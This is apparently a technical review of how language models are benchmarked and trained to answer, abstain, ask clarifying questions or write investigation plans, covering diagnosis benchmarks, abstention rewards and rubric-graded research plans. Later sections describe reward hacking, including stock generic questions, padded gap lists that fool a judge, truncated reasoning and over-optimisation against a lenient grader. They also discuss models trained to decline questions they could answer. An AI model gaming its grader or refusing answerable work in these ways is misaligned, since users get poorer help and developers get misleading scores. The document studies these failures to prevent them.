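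A second language model, the gatekeeper, has the full case file and reveals only what the first asks for. Each visit with questions costs $300, and each test has a price based on a US health system's price list. At the end, an LLM judge compares the diagnosis with the published one on a five-point scale, where 4 or more counts as correct. Marking a diagnosis is easier than marking a plan because the judge has the answer. When Microsoft's doctors marked 112 of the diagnoses, they disagreed with the judge on five.

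| Who chose the tests | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| o3 with MAI-DxO, limited budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| o3 with MAI-DxO, no budget limit | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| o3 with MAI-DxO, several runs combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

MAI-DxO is Microsoft's system of prompts that has one model play five doctors. The first keeps a ranked list of possible diagnoses, the second picks tests that distinguish between them, and the third argues against the leading diagnosis. The fourth looks for cheaper tests, and the fifth checks for mistakes. The first four roles produce much of what belongs in an investigation plan.

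One patient had drunk hand sanitiser while in hospital for alcohol withdrawal. On its own, o3 focused on a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other expensive tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. With MAI-DxO, it asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests, confirmed the answer with a targeted test, and reached the right diagnosis for $795. A judge who read only the list of tests o3 ordered on its own might have rated that plan as thorough.

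Reporting accuracy and cost separately doesn't settle how to trade one against the other. Combining several runs gets 5.6 percentage points more cases right than the limited-budget version but costs $4,788 more per case, or about $85,000 for each additional correct diagnosis. Whether that is worth paying depends on what a wrong diagnosis would do to the patient, which neither accuracy nor cost measures.

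The comparison with doctors attracted the most criticism, and Nori and colleagues acknowledge many of the problems. The doctors were generalists who might normally have referred such cases to a specialist, and they couldn't search the internet or consult colleagues. They also worked on only the 56 newest cases, while the models' figures cover all 304, although the models did better on the newest ones. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, argue that comparing the two is the wrong question because people and AI together tend to do better than either alone. A bigger gap for grading investigations is that none of the patients were healthy, so the benchmark can't show whether a model would order expensive tests for someone with nothing wrong. That mistake is similar to writing a plan when a direct answer would do. *ActiveMedAgent* (2026) presents a later diagnosis system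 that avoids free-form test requests, and argues that they are harder for clinicians to audit than choices from a fixed set.

Replaying old cases also raises the problem of tests that nobody ran. At first, Nori and colleagues had the gatekeeper reply that such results were unavailable, but this hinted that the model was on the wrong track and discouraged reasonable alternatives. They switched to invented results that fitted the rest of the case, but invented results can also mislead. In *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, Zhu, Li and Mao (2026) had open models invent laboratory results for real emergency patients. When the models were simply prompted to act as gatekeepers, their results carried 16% to 32% of the diagnostic information in the real ones by one measure, and 43% to 62% by another. A model that orders the right test may therefore get an uninformative result.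 The researchers didn't test Microsoft's gatekeeper, which may be better.

*Diagnosing Before the Answer* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach. Its benchmark of 9,302 real chest-pain cases returns only results that the hospital recorded. If a model orders anything else, the benchmark still charges for it and reports that no result exists. This keeps the evidence real, but a model can't get credit for a sensible route that the hospital didn't take. *Safe to Stop?* (2026), which replays abdominal-pain cases, has the same limitation.

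Hindsight can also enter through the description of the case. Zhu and colleagues gave four models either the information staff recorded when the patient arrived or a summary of the kind benchmarks use, which draws on notes written after the diagnosis. Accuracy was 25.4% with the arrival information and 39.7% with the summary, and removing disease names from the text did not change the gap. Some of the extra detail could have come from talking to the patient, so the difference is an upper limit on the effect of hindsight. The ranking of six interactive agents barely changed, which suggests that such benchmarks are better for comparing systems than for predicting their accuracy. The shop question has a similar flaw because it mentions the new tracking tool, which an owner who did not suspect it might well have left out.

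Wu and colleagues also separated choosing tests from interpreting them. They ran each model with only the opening information, with the complete record, and with the freedom to order its own tests. If a model scores 2 with the opening information, 4 with the complete record and 3.2 when it chooses its own tests, its choices achieved 60% of the possible improvement. Most of the ten open models they tested achieved between 40% and 80%. But 45% of the cases that models got wrong when choosing their own tests, they also got wrong with the complete record, so better choices alone would not have been enough in those cases.

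The same method would work for written plans. One group of people could decide about the checkout page using only the owner's question, a second using the results of the plan's steps, and a third using every record the shop has. A plan is well chosen if its results lead to decisions close to those made with all the records.

Average scores can hide the mistakes that matter most. The best model in Wu and colleagues' main test diagnosed about half the patients correctly, at less than a third of the typical cost of any other model. But it missed 30% of the conditions that need urgent treatment, such as heart attacks, while the model with the second-highest score missed 24%. Someone grading plans for the shop could separately count how often a plan leaves a harmful page in place.

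### Using the methods together

Sequential diagnosis grades an agent's decisions, which is not quite the same as grading a plan. The agent sees each result before choosing the next test, so it doesn't have to commit in advance to what a result would mean. The agent can also be right by luck. A model that checked nothing and told the owner to withdraw the page would be right about 30% of the time, if that estimate is fair.

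A developer needs many cases to tell skill from luck. If one model's plans lead to the right decision 80% of the time and another's 60%, detecting that difference at the usual levels of statistical significance and power would take about 80 cases for each model. That is impractical at 103 hours a case, but many everyday investigations take an hour or two, and past cases with a known cause can be replayed in much less time.

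One practical approach is to have an LLM judge score every plan, ask an expert to re-score some of them, and carry out a random sample of the plans. The sample should include plans with low scores, because otherwise nobody will discover the good plans that the judge scored too low.

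## Rewarding the choice between answering, declining and planning

Grades used in training become incentives, so the developer has to balance the credit for a plan against the scores for right and wrong answers. The model guesses if plans get too little credit, as it does under ordinary right-or-wrong marking, and writes plans for questions it could have answered if they get too much.

### The break-even chance of being right

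Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses λ points, and any plan earns r points. A model whose chance of being right is q can expect q − λ(1 − q) points from answering. That is more than r only if:

> q > (r + λ) / (1 + λ)

The right-hand side is the break-even chance. Below it, the model scores better by writing a plan.

| Credit for a plan | Break-even with no penalty for a wrong answer | With a penalty of 1 | With a penalty of 3 |
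|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50% | 75% |
| 0.3 | 30% | 65% | 82.5% |
| 0.8 | 80% | 90% | 95% |

In the shop example, the model gives the tracking tool a 50% chance of being the cause. With a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, blaming the tool scores zero on average, so a plan scores higher even if it gets only a small credit. But with a credit of 0.8, a plan also scores higher when the model is 85% sure, because answering would score only 0.7 on average. The owner would then spend half an hour checking something the model could usually have told them.

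The formula also works for abstention, with r as the credit for "I don't know". *TruthRL* (2025), a training scheme that several later ones build on, gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for expressing uncertainty and −1 for a wrong answer, so its break-even chance is 50%.

Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, varied the credit while keeping the penalty at 1. They trained two small open models on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams and counted how often each then chose "I don't know":

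| Credit for "I don't know" | Break-even chance | Granite (2 billion parameters) | Qwen (4 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 7% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 78% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 100% | 41% |

Before training, Granite got 47% of the questions right and Qwen 68%. Granite's sudden jump probably occurred because a break-even chance of 50% is just above Granite's average accuracy. The same credit can barely affect one model and make another stop answering. At a credit of 0.3, Qwen's wrong answers fell from 32.5% to 10.3%, but its right answers also fell, from 67.5% to 48%. The test set had only about 100 questions, so these figures are rough.

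### What a plan should earn

In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) treat the reward for abstaining as the usefulness of what happens next, such as passing the question to an expert. By the same reasoning, the reward for a plan should reflect how useful it is to the user compared with a right answer.

Suppose the short shop plan leads the owner to the right answer 90% of the time and to a wrong one 10% of the time, and we deduct 0.1 points for the work. With a penalty of 1, the plan is worth 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.7, so the model should answer directly only if it is more than 85% sure. Suppose the four-phase plan with the customer survey leads to the right answer 60% of the time, and we deduct 0.3 points for the work. That plan is worth 0.6 − 0.4 − 0.3 = −0.1, which is less than "I don't know".

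A developer can't measure this for every training question, so the credit has to come from a grader. Suppose the grader gives a good plan 0.8, a bad plan −0.2 and "I don't know" 0.1. If 90% of the model's plans are good, a plan scores 0.7 on average, and answering is better only when the model is more than 85% sure. If only 20% are good, a plan scores nothing on average, so the model does better to answer when it is more than 55% sure and to decline otherwise. Planning beats declining once more than 30% of the plans are good. A flat credit of 0.7 for any plan would set the same 85% threshold even for a model whose plans were useless.

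Another way to tie credit to quality is to measure how much a step helps. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) does this for clarifying questions. A separate language model estimates the probability of the known right answer with and without the information a question brings in, and the reward is the logarithm of the ratio. If the information raised the probability of "the tracking tool" from 50% to 90%, the reward would be about 0.59, and if the probability stayed at 50%, the reward would be zero. The separate model stays fixed during training so that the reward doesn't drift as the trained model changes. A developer with records of past investigations could reward the steps of a plan in the same way.

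### Abstain-R1: credit for naming the gap

*Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) bases part of the reward for abstaining on what the model writes next. In one example, a problem defines x but asks for x² + y. The model should answer "I don't know" and point out that the problem never defines y. It earns less if it asks for some other detail.

They know which training questions have an answer, so the rewards differ:

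| | Right answer | Wrong answer | "I don't know" without the right gap | "I don't know" with the right gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The question has an answer | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| The question has no answer | Not possible | 0 | 0.3 | 1 |

A model usually can't be certain whether a question has an answer. Suppose it would be right on 80% of answerable questions and would name the gap correctly on half of the unanswerable ones. Let u be the probability that the question has no answer. Answering earns 0.8(1 − u) on average. Abstaining earns 0.65u − (1 − u), where 0.65 is the average of 1 for naming the gap correctly and 0.3 for failing to. Abstaining therefore earns more only if u is above about 0.73. This threshold would be 0.64 for a model that always named the gap and 0.86 for one that never did, so a model that is good at identifying gaps has more reason to abstain and name them.

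Under this scheme, though, if a question has an answer and the model has no idea what it is, a wild guess earns 0 and "I don't know" earns −1. The rewards therefore train a model to recognise incomplete questions, such as the shop question, but discourage it from admitting ignorance about complete ones, such as the question about Adam Kalai's birthday.

Liang and colleagues started from a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters. They first trained it to imitate 4,600 worked examples and then used reinforcement learning on a mixture in which about 30% of the questions had no answer. They also trained versions with one ingredient missing:

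| Version | Right on answerable questions | "I don't know" on answerable questions | "I don't know" on unanswerable questions | Also named the right gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% | 0.6% |
| Worked examples only | 55.4% | 17.3% | 51.9% | 37.0% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 53.3% | 12.5% | 65.1% | 8.5% |
| No credit for naming the gap | 55.9% | 17.2% | 64.5% | 50.2% |
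| No unanswerable questions | 67.5% | 0.5% | 4.4% | 3.1% |
| Full Abstain-R1 | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% | 55.1% |

The full method works well for such a small model. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger but now old model, named the right gap on 46.5% of the unanswerable questions. But the credit for naming the gap added only about five percentage points. The worked examples mattered much more, probably because reinforcement learning can only strengthen replies that a model already produces sometimes. Jha and colleagues had the same problem with open-ended mathematics, where Granite almost never said "I don't know" before training and never did afterwards. A model that rarely writes investigation plans would need examples of good ones first.

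Liang and colleagues emphasise that Abstain-R1's accuracy on answerable questions rose from 48.8% to 57.2%. But the version trained without unanswerable questions got 67.5% right, and it hardly ever declined a question it could have answered, whereas Abstain-R1 declined one in five.

The penalty for abstaining on answerable questions limits this problem. Without it, the break-even probability in the worked case falls from 0.73 to 0.55. In the experiment, removing the penalty raised needless abstentions from 20.4% to 36.2% and reduced accuracy to 46.1%, although the model also named more gaps. A penalty of 0.5 gave nearly the same accuracy as a penalty of 1.

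Prompting is a serious alternative to training with rewards. When Liang and colleagues put five examples in the prompt of a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters, the share of gaps it named correctly rose from 30.7% to 60.1%, higher than Abstain-R1's share. Its accuracy on answerable questions fell by only about one percentage point, to 70.8%.

### ACA-RL: asking earns more than declining

*Ask, Condition or Abstain* describes a training method, ACA-RL, that sorts replies to incomplete problems into five kinds of behaviour. In one of its problems, Olivia answers all ten questions in a contest where right answers add points and wrong ones subtract them, and she scores 29. The task is to work out how many she got right, but the points per question are missing.

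| Behaviour | What the model might reply | Reward in training | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for the missing premise | "How many points does each right answer add, and each wrong one subtract?" | 1.0 | 100 |
| Gives a conditional answer | "If right answers add a and wrong ones subtract b, she got (29 + 10b) / (a + b) right." | 0.6 | 75 |
| Abstains | "The problem doesn't give enough information." | 0.3 | 50 |
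| States an assumption and answers | "Assuming 5 points for a right answer and −2 for a wrong one, she got 7 right." | −0.3 | 25 |
| Silently makes up the missing premise | "She got 7 right." | −1.0 | 0 |

To make the training data, the researchers had a language model map out the solution to a complete problem, find a condition that the answer depended on, and remove or change it. This produced 120,000 incomplete problems. They tested the trained models on 274 separate problems that people had checked. GPT-5 sorted the replies into the five categories, and its choices matched human labels on at least 95% of sampled replies.

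The table gives average benchmark scores after three kinds of training. "Answer-only" training used complete problems and rewarded right answers. "I don't know" training also included incomplete problems and rewarded the model for declining them.

| Model | Answer-only | "I don't know" | ACA-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8.7 | 48.7 | 51.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 5.3 | 49.4 | 57.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.2 | 51.3 | 53.6 |

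Answer-only training is clearly bad for this skill, since scores below 10 mean that the models made up the missing premise in most cases. ACA-RL's advantage over "I don't know" training is much smaller. A model that declined every problem would score 50, so a score of 51.7 is hardly better. A model that asked a good question half the time and invented a number the other half would also score 50, so similar averages can reflect very different behaviour. The same five categories determined both the reward and the score, which favours ACA-RL.

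Abstention rose quickly at the start of training, while questions and conditional answers increased gradually and replaced some of the abstentions. This makes sense because "I don't know" fits every incomplete problem, whereas a useful question has to be tailored to the problem at hand. Investigation plans are harder still, so a developer who stops training early may get a model that has learned only to decline.

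Rewarding a question as highly as a right answer could also make a model ask too much. Suppose the earlier model, which is right on 80% of answerable questions, earns 0 for an unnecessary question. Asking then has a higher expected reward than answering whenever the chance that something is missing exceeds 29%, compared with 73% for abstaining under Abstain-R1. The results show little sign of widespread over-asking. Qwen3-8B scored 91.5% on grade-school mathematics after ACA-RL and 93.9% after answer-only training, and its average on a broader set of tasks was the same. In shorter training runs, though, raising the proportion of incomplete problems from 10% to 50% increased the benchmark score from 28 to 53 but lowered the grade-school mathematics score from 92% to 82%.

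Neither method rewards a whole plan. In the shop example, "I'd need to know whether completed payments fell too" could earn full marks from Abstain-R1. Saying where to find the payment records, what each result would mean and when to stop would not raise the score. ACA-RL could give full marks for asking the owner whether the tracking tool is dropping orders, which the owner doesn't know. Its models also never receive replies to their questions, so the training can't reward them for using replies well. Both methods rely on problems with a known gap, usually because someone created it, and there is no marking key for what is missing from a real shop's question.

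### Credit that varies with the question

A flat credit for abstaining treats easy and hard questions alike, and it can stop a model from learning to answer. *To Answer or to Abstain* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested such a credit on a search agent, a model that looks things up in several steps before answering. Wrong answers carried no penalty, so with a credit of 0.05, answering should have been the better choice whenever the agent had more than a 5% chance of being right. With no credit, the agent learned to answer 49% of questions correctly. With the 0.05 credit, it abstained 99.9% of the time and got nothing right. An untrained agent seldom completes a search successfully but can decline immediately, so it apparently never practised searching long enough to learn that answering brought more reward.

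Their method, AWA-RL, first measures how often an ordinary version of the agent gets each training question right. Abstaining then earns a credit of 1 − s^γ, where s is that success rate (with a minimum of 5%) and γ is a "courage" setting between 0 and 1. When γ is 1, abstaining earns 0.5 on a question the agent gets right half the time and 0.9 on one it gets right a tenth of the time. When γ is 0.2, the best setting they found, those credits fall to 0.13 and 0.37, which lowers the break-even success rate from 50% to about 25%. The method also reduces the credit when the agent abstains more than expected across a batch of questions, and raises it when the agent abstains less.

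In an agent first trained on worked examples of searches, AWA-RL raised the share of answers that were correct from 55.9% to 66.2%. Accuracy across all questions fell only from 55.2% to 52.9%. The closest fixed credit, 0.2, gave 64.9% and 48.8%, so the adjustable credit kept accuracy about four points higher. An agent trained from scratch also avoided the collapse. The tests covered only one model, with 7 billion parameters. The method also requires the developer to run the model on the whole training set beforehand.

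*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates difficulty during training. The model attempts each question eight times, and the credit for abstaining is 1 − 2p, where p is the share of its answers, excluding abstentions, that were right. With a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, the break-even chance of being right stays at 50%, but the advantage of making the better choice between answering and abstaining doubles. Adding this credit directly to the reward slightly reduced accuracy, because the training compares each attempt with the group's average, and a generous credit for abstaining made the rare right answer to a hard question stand out less. Pan and colleagues therefore apply the adjustment after that comparison, and only to abstentions. In a single training run, this was a modest improvement over a flat credit, beating it on 17 of 31 sets of test questions.

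Credit for plans could vary in the same way, so that a plan gets little credit when the model usually gets the question right. But Zhang and colleagues warn that models tend to know less about minority cultures and less common languages, so their method may teach an agent to decline questions in these areas more often. If the same happened with plans, users asking these questions would more often have to do the research themselves, while other users got answers.

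### When training ignores the arithmetic

The break-even formula describes what would earn the most points. Reinforcement learning compares replies with each other instead of calculating that, and the method of comparison can cancel out the developer's choice of credit and penalty.

Most of these experiments use a training method called GRPO. For each question, GRPO takes a group of replies, subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's reward, and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) points out that when a group contains only two different rewards, the size of the gap between them doesn't affect the result. Suppose two of eight replies are plans and six are wrong answers. After the division, each plan counts as +1.73 and each wrong answer as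 −0.58, whether a plan earned 0.05 or 0.8. This may partly explain why such a tiny credit made Zhang and colleagues' agent give up.

He and colleagues removed the division and scaled down the rewards that would otherwise have become enormous. A model with 4 billion parameters then learned to follow a confidence target written in the prompt. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, the share of questions the model abstained on rose from about 19% to about 49%, and the accuracy of its answers rose from 68% to 81%. That accuracy is still below the 90% target, but the result suggests that users could one day choose how sure a model must be before it answers instead of offering a plan.

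A more serious failure can occur even without that division. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, trained a small model on a mix of easy and hard questions, chosen so that answering everything would lose points. Within ten training steps, its median probability of answering the easy questions fell from 100% to under 1%, though it still got at least 94% of them right when forced to answer. Training on the hard questions had made it decline in general. When the researchers removed the reward signal from those questions, the probability of answering the easy ones did not fall. Once the model almost never answered, it had almost no successful answers to learn from. A larger model recovered, but only after more than 6,000 steps. The average reward rises towards zero during such a collapse, so a developer watching only that number would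 think training was going well.

Their remedy is to take the choice away from the model during training. The model must always answer and report its confidence, and ordinary software decides afterwards whether to show the answer. In the experiments, a right answer earned 2 points, and the confidence report earned 1 minus the square of its error. At 80% confidence, a right answer therefore earned 2.96 points and a wrong one earned 0.36. Without the 2 points for a right answer, a model could get a perfect score by deliberately answering wrongly and reporting 0% confidence.

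This method suits investigation plans because a complete plan already includes a provisional answer and a confidence level. A developer could train those two parts on questions with known answers and use the break-even formula to decide when the user also gets a plan. Che and colleagues tested the method only on short factual questions, and they measured confidence from the model's internal activity rather than from its written output.

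Stating the scoring rule in the prompt does not replace training. Kalai and colleagues proposed telling models how sure they must be before answering. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested this with 12 versions of small open models. At a threshold of 75%, adding a line that allowed only an answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed abstention by less than one percentage point, so the models were responding to the permission to abstain and not to the threshold. According to Moon, four leading commercial models in an earlier test by Kalai and colleagues abstained more as the threshold rose, but at 75% and 90% they still scored worse than if they had always abstained. A developer who asks for plans "when you are less than 80% sure" should therefore try other percentages and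 see whether the model's responses change.

### Gaming the credit and asking too much

Any credit for a question or a plan gives the model a reason to find the cheapest reply that earns it. *Asking What Matters* (2026), which rewards clarifying questions about software tasks, describes how a model can settle on a few stock questions that suit almost any task. "What behaviour did you expect?" is never exactly redundant, and a user can usually answer it. The reward therefore takes four things into account:

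- whether the task description already contains the answer
- whether the question is generic or repeats another one
- whether a typical user could answer it
- how much that kind of information usually matters for the task

The equivalent in a plan is "check your data sources for errors", which would suit the shop and nearly every other business. A grader could catch such a step by asking whether it would also appear in plans for unrelated questions.

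Abstain-R1 has a different weak point, because a language model judges whether the reply names the right gap. A reply that listed ten possible gaps might pass by including the right one. Liang and colleagues used a deliberately strict judge in training to make this trick harder, and the average reply became shorter over most of the training, which is some evidence that the model wasn't padding its answers. But a strict judge would also reject more of the reasonable plans that differ from its reference.

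Rewards for efficiency can also go wrong. Tsvilodub and colleagues deducted up to half a point for reasoning that continued after the model had noticed missing information. A model could avoid the deduction by stopping sooner or by noticing later. When they checked, their models had mostly stopped sooner, with reasoning 44% shorter on average and only a small loss of accuracy on answerable questions. But a model that has to write an investigation plan needs to keep reasoning after it notices the gap, to work out the rival answers and the checks. The same deduction would teach it to report only that the payment figures are missing and leave the owner to work out the rest.

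## Training models to write better plans

Rewarding a model for offering plans at the right moment achieves little if the plans are poor. To train it to write better ones, a developer needs thousands of problems and a way to grade each attempt. Carrying out every plan would be too slow, but published papers can be used instead, because each describes a problem and what a competent team did about it. The models trained this way write research plans, such as designs for machine learning experiments, so the results apply only partly to questions like the shop's.

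### From papers to hidden rubrics

Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, borrowed the idea from academic supervision, where a supervisor criticises a student's plan before any experiment starts. They turned each paper into a training problem in four steps:

1. A language model, Llama 4 Maverick, reads the paper and picks out up to three ideas that seem new.
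2. For each idea, it describes the situation the researchers were in before they had it, including their aims, constraints and main uncertainties. This description is the research goal.
3. It writes 15 criteria that a good plan should meet, leaving out results, which no plan could predict. It also summarises what the researchers did as a reference plan.
4. A second model, Claude 4 Sonnet, cuts the criteria to ten and keeps the best of the three problems.

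The model in training receives only the research goal. One goal was to design an automatic system for improving the documentation that language models read before using software tools. Some of the ten criteria in its rubric repeat requirements in the goal, such as full automation. Others appear only in the rubric, such as the requirements that the system try out a wide range of uses and stop revising once successive versions are similar enough.

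The resulting collection, ResearchPlanGen, has 6,872 training goals from machine learning papers and 6,573 from preprints in eight quantitative subjects. It also includes a medical set.

### The reward

Goel and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B, an open model, and graded its plans with a copy of the same model that stayed fixed during training. The copy is given the rubric and the reference plan, so it can grade plans it couldn't have written. The method doesn't need a stronger model, which matters to a company training the strongest model there is.

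The reward for a plan is:

> Reward = criteria satisfied ÷ total criteria − penalty

The penalty is 1 if the final plan exceeds 750 words or lacks the tags that mark where it begins and ends, and 0 otherwise. Reasoning before the final plan doesn't count towards the limit. A plan that satisfies four of ten criteria earns 0.4 at 700 words but −0.6 at 800, which is less than a short plan that satisfies none. In early experiments without a limit, plans grew much longer, because a longer plan has more chances to satisfy a criterion and LLM judges tend to give longer plans higher scores.

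A plan doesn't satisfy a criterion just by mentioning it. The grader first lists the plan's weaknesses, a step that made it stricter, and then checks the relevant part of the plan against seven general guidelines. If that part violates even one guideline, the plan gets no credit for the criterion. The guidelines come partly from faults that people had found in AI-written research ideas. The table illustrates each one with a fault from a plan for the shop:

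| Guideline | A fault it should catch |
|---|---|
| Handles all criteria | The plan counts payments after the change but not before it |
| Detailed, specific solution | "Check the payment data", with no dates |
| No overlooked flaws or weaknesses | A step relies on device records that the payment provider doesn't keep |
| Well-justified rationale | The plan hires an analyst without explaining why a free check wouldn't do |
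| Cost and effort efficient | A ten-week experiment comes before a half-hour comparison |
| No ethical issues | The owner sends customers' names to an outside analyst |
| Consistent with overall plan | The plan keeps the new page, but a later step assumes the old one is back |

The specific criteria and the general guidelines both helped to improve the plans. Goel and colleagues tested this on a smaller model with 4 billion parameters, using Claude 4 Sonnet to grade its plans. Before training, the model's plans satisfied 12.0% of the criteria. Training with the full reward raised this to 29.7%, compared with 20.9% using only the guidelines and 19.8% using only the specific criteria.

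### Imitating good plans

A simpler method is to train the model to imitate the reference plans. This made the small model much worse. The share of criteria it satisfied fell from 12.0% to 3.4%, even though the reference plans satisfied 24.1%. The model copied their style, down to the first word, but began to miss requirements stated outright in the research goal. Meanwhile, it got steadily better at predicting the text of reference plans it hadn't seen, which is the usual sign that imitation is working.

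The quality of the examples is probably part of the reason. Goel and colleagues found that Llama 4 Maverick's summaries were vague and left out important details. In a later project, PaperGym, imitation had little effect, changing average scores by only −1.0 to +0.9 points. Worked examples were the most useful ingredient in Abstain-R1, but they taught a model to say "I don't know" and identify what information was missing, which is much easier to copy than the reasoning behind a plan. A developer could still use a few carefully written investigation plans to teach the format, then rely on rewards to improve the content.

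### What the experts preferred

Goel and colleagues recruited 25 machine learning experts to compare plans from the trained and original versions of Qwen3-30B. For each of 100 research goals, three experts spent 45 minutes each comparing the plans, or 225 hours in total. One person in a pilot had used a language model to do the work, so the team hid instructions in white text to catch anyone else who tried.

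| Which plan is better? | Share preferring the trained model's plan |
|---|---|
| Overall usefulness to a graduate student | 70.0% |
| Meeting the requirements of the goal | 77.1% |
| Soundness, including checks of competing explanations | 72.5% |
| Likely research outcomes | 73.4% |
| Clarity about what to do, how and why | 43.7% |
| Feasibility, with few unnecessary steps | 36.4% |

When all three experts agreed, they chose the trained model's plan 31 times and the original's twice. The average score rose from 7.3 to 7.9 out of 10, where 8 means a clear plan with only minor mistakes. So the training worked, at least for readers judging plans for a graduate student. A shop owner would probably care more about the last two rows of the table, where the trained model did worse. The figure for likely outcomes is also only a prediction, since nobody carried out the plans. *The Ideation–Execution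 Gap* found that such predictions are too favorable to AI-written ideas.

The experts' preferences are a useful check on LLM judges. A panel of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet picked the same plan as the experts for 69% of the goals, compared with about 56% expected by chance. Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.297. GPT-5 was the best individual judge, with a κ of 0.44. Claude 4 Sonnet agreed with the experts exactly half the time, for a κ of 0.08. Unfortunately, Goel and colleagues had used Claude as the judge throughout development to compare methods and decide when to stop training. On individual criteria, Claude matched the experts less than half the time, mostly because it was far stricter.

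No experts reviewed plans outside machine learning, so the evidence there depends on the judges. The panel's rubric scores rose by a relative 12% to 22% across the three sets of goals, though GPT-5's own plans still scored much higher. But when the judges compared two medical plans directly, GPT-5 chose the trained model's plan 61% of the time and Gemini 69%, while Claude chose it only 28.5%. It is therefore unclear whether the training improved medical plans.

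### Training for too long

The frozen grader's scores kept rising throughout training, but scores from Claude, the stronger grader, stopped keeping pace after about 120 steps. This is over-optimisation, which means training past the point where higher scores mean better work. Later plans contained more superfluous detail, which may have raised the frozen grader's scores without improving the plans. Goel and colleagues therefore used the model from step 100 for their main machine learning results.

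The two graders disagreed most clearly about efficiency. The frozen grader's scores for it rose during training, while Claude's fell. The experts' low feasibility ratings suggest that Claude was right here, despite its poor record overall. The 750-word limit could not prevent the problem, because even a short plan can propose a lot of unnecessary work.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) studied the same problem in medical and scientific answers, using three stronger models as a reference panel. A version of Qwen3-30B gave credit that the panel would have withheld in 37% of its judgements on medical criteria and 31% on scientific ones. It withheld credit that the panel would have given in at most 1.5%. Asking the grader to list weaknesses first, as Goel and colleagues did, should reduce this leniency, but a model trained against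 such a grader has many mistakes to exploit.

This happened when Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model with GPT-4o-mini, a weak grader. Among the medical criteria the model had just started to earn credit for, the share that the whole panel rejected rose from 39% to 65%. Often the answer contained only one of two things that a criterion required. With a stronger grader, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

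Even an accurate grader can't make up for a poor rubric. When the panel used the rubric, it preferred answers from the model trained with the stronger grader on 86% of medical questions. Without the rubric, it preferred the original model's answers on 78%. About 90% of the rubric's weight was for including something, and only about 9% was for being correct or leaving something out. The trained model's answers were more complete, but also longer, less relevant and less accurate.

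Developers can watch for over-optimisation with a second judge. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a stronger judge from a different model family to re-mark the same replies every 20 training steps, and tracks how many criteria only the training judge accepts. A company training the strongest model has no stronger judge, but Mahmoud and colleagues suggest a measure that doesn't need one. The model writes answers with the rubric in view, and the researchers calculate how likely it would have been to write the same answers without it. In all four main runs, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the panel's highest score, so it could indicate when to stop training.

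### Criteria that repeat the question

The research goal in the software documentation problem asks for a "fully automated" system, and one criterion is that the system must be fully automated. A model can largely satisfy this criterion by repeating the phrase. *PaperGym* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem criterion leakage and measures it by asking a language model which criteria someone could infer from the question alone. By this measure, 31% of the criteria for ResearchPlanGen's machine learning goals could be inferred, and 34% of those for its preprints.

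Some of this leakage is harmless, because a plan should meet the user's stated requirements. A grader that follows the seven guidelines should also reject a plan that contains only a promise to meet them. But a lenient grader will often accept the promise, so the model earns points without learning what a good plan needs beyond the stated requirements.

Wang and colleagues reduced the leakage by drawing each question only from a paper's goal and background, and the reference answer only from its method and experimental design. They left out the numerical results. A language model then proposes criteria twice, once from the question alone and once from the question and answer together. It merges the two lists, ranks the criteria by importance and keeps ten. This process produced 20,000 problems in computer science, physics and economics, with leakage of 3.7%.

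For the shop, the question would include only what the owner knew on the first day, and the criteria would come from how the owner eventually solved the problem. "Considers whether the new tracking tool is at fault" is a weak criterion because the owner already mentioned the tool. "Compares orders with a record that doesn't pass through the tool" is better because the model has to think of that comparison itself.

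PaperGym uses each rubric in two stages of training. In the first, the model writes a plan from the question alone. The same model, with the rubric in its prompt, then calculates how likely each possible next word is at every point in that plan. Training moves the probabilities the model gives without the rubric towards those it gives with it, so the model gets feedback on every word instead of one score for the whole plan. The second stage is reinforcement learning with a frozen grader, much as in Goel and colleagues' method. The ten specific criteria count for 70% of the reward and the seven general guidelines for 30%.

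The table shows scores out of 100 for Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. The two PaperGym tests cover new methods and experimental design, and ResearchQA consists of research questions from many fields.

| Test | Before training | Imitation | First stage only | Second stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResearchPlanGen, machine learning | 20.3 | 17.9 | 23.2 | 20.8 | 23.5 |
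| PaperGym, methods | 18.7 | 17.5 | 21.4 | 20.3 | 24.5 |
| PaperGym, experimental design | 17.0 | 15.7 | 18.0 | 19.2 | 21.9 |
| ResearchQA | 66.7 | 67.5 | 69.2 | 71.0 | 73.5 |
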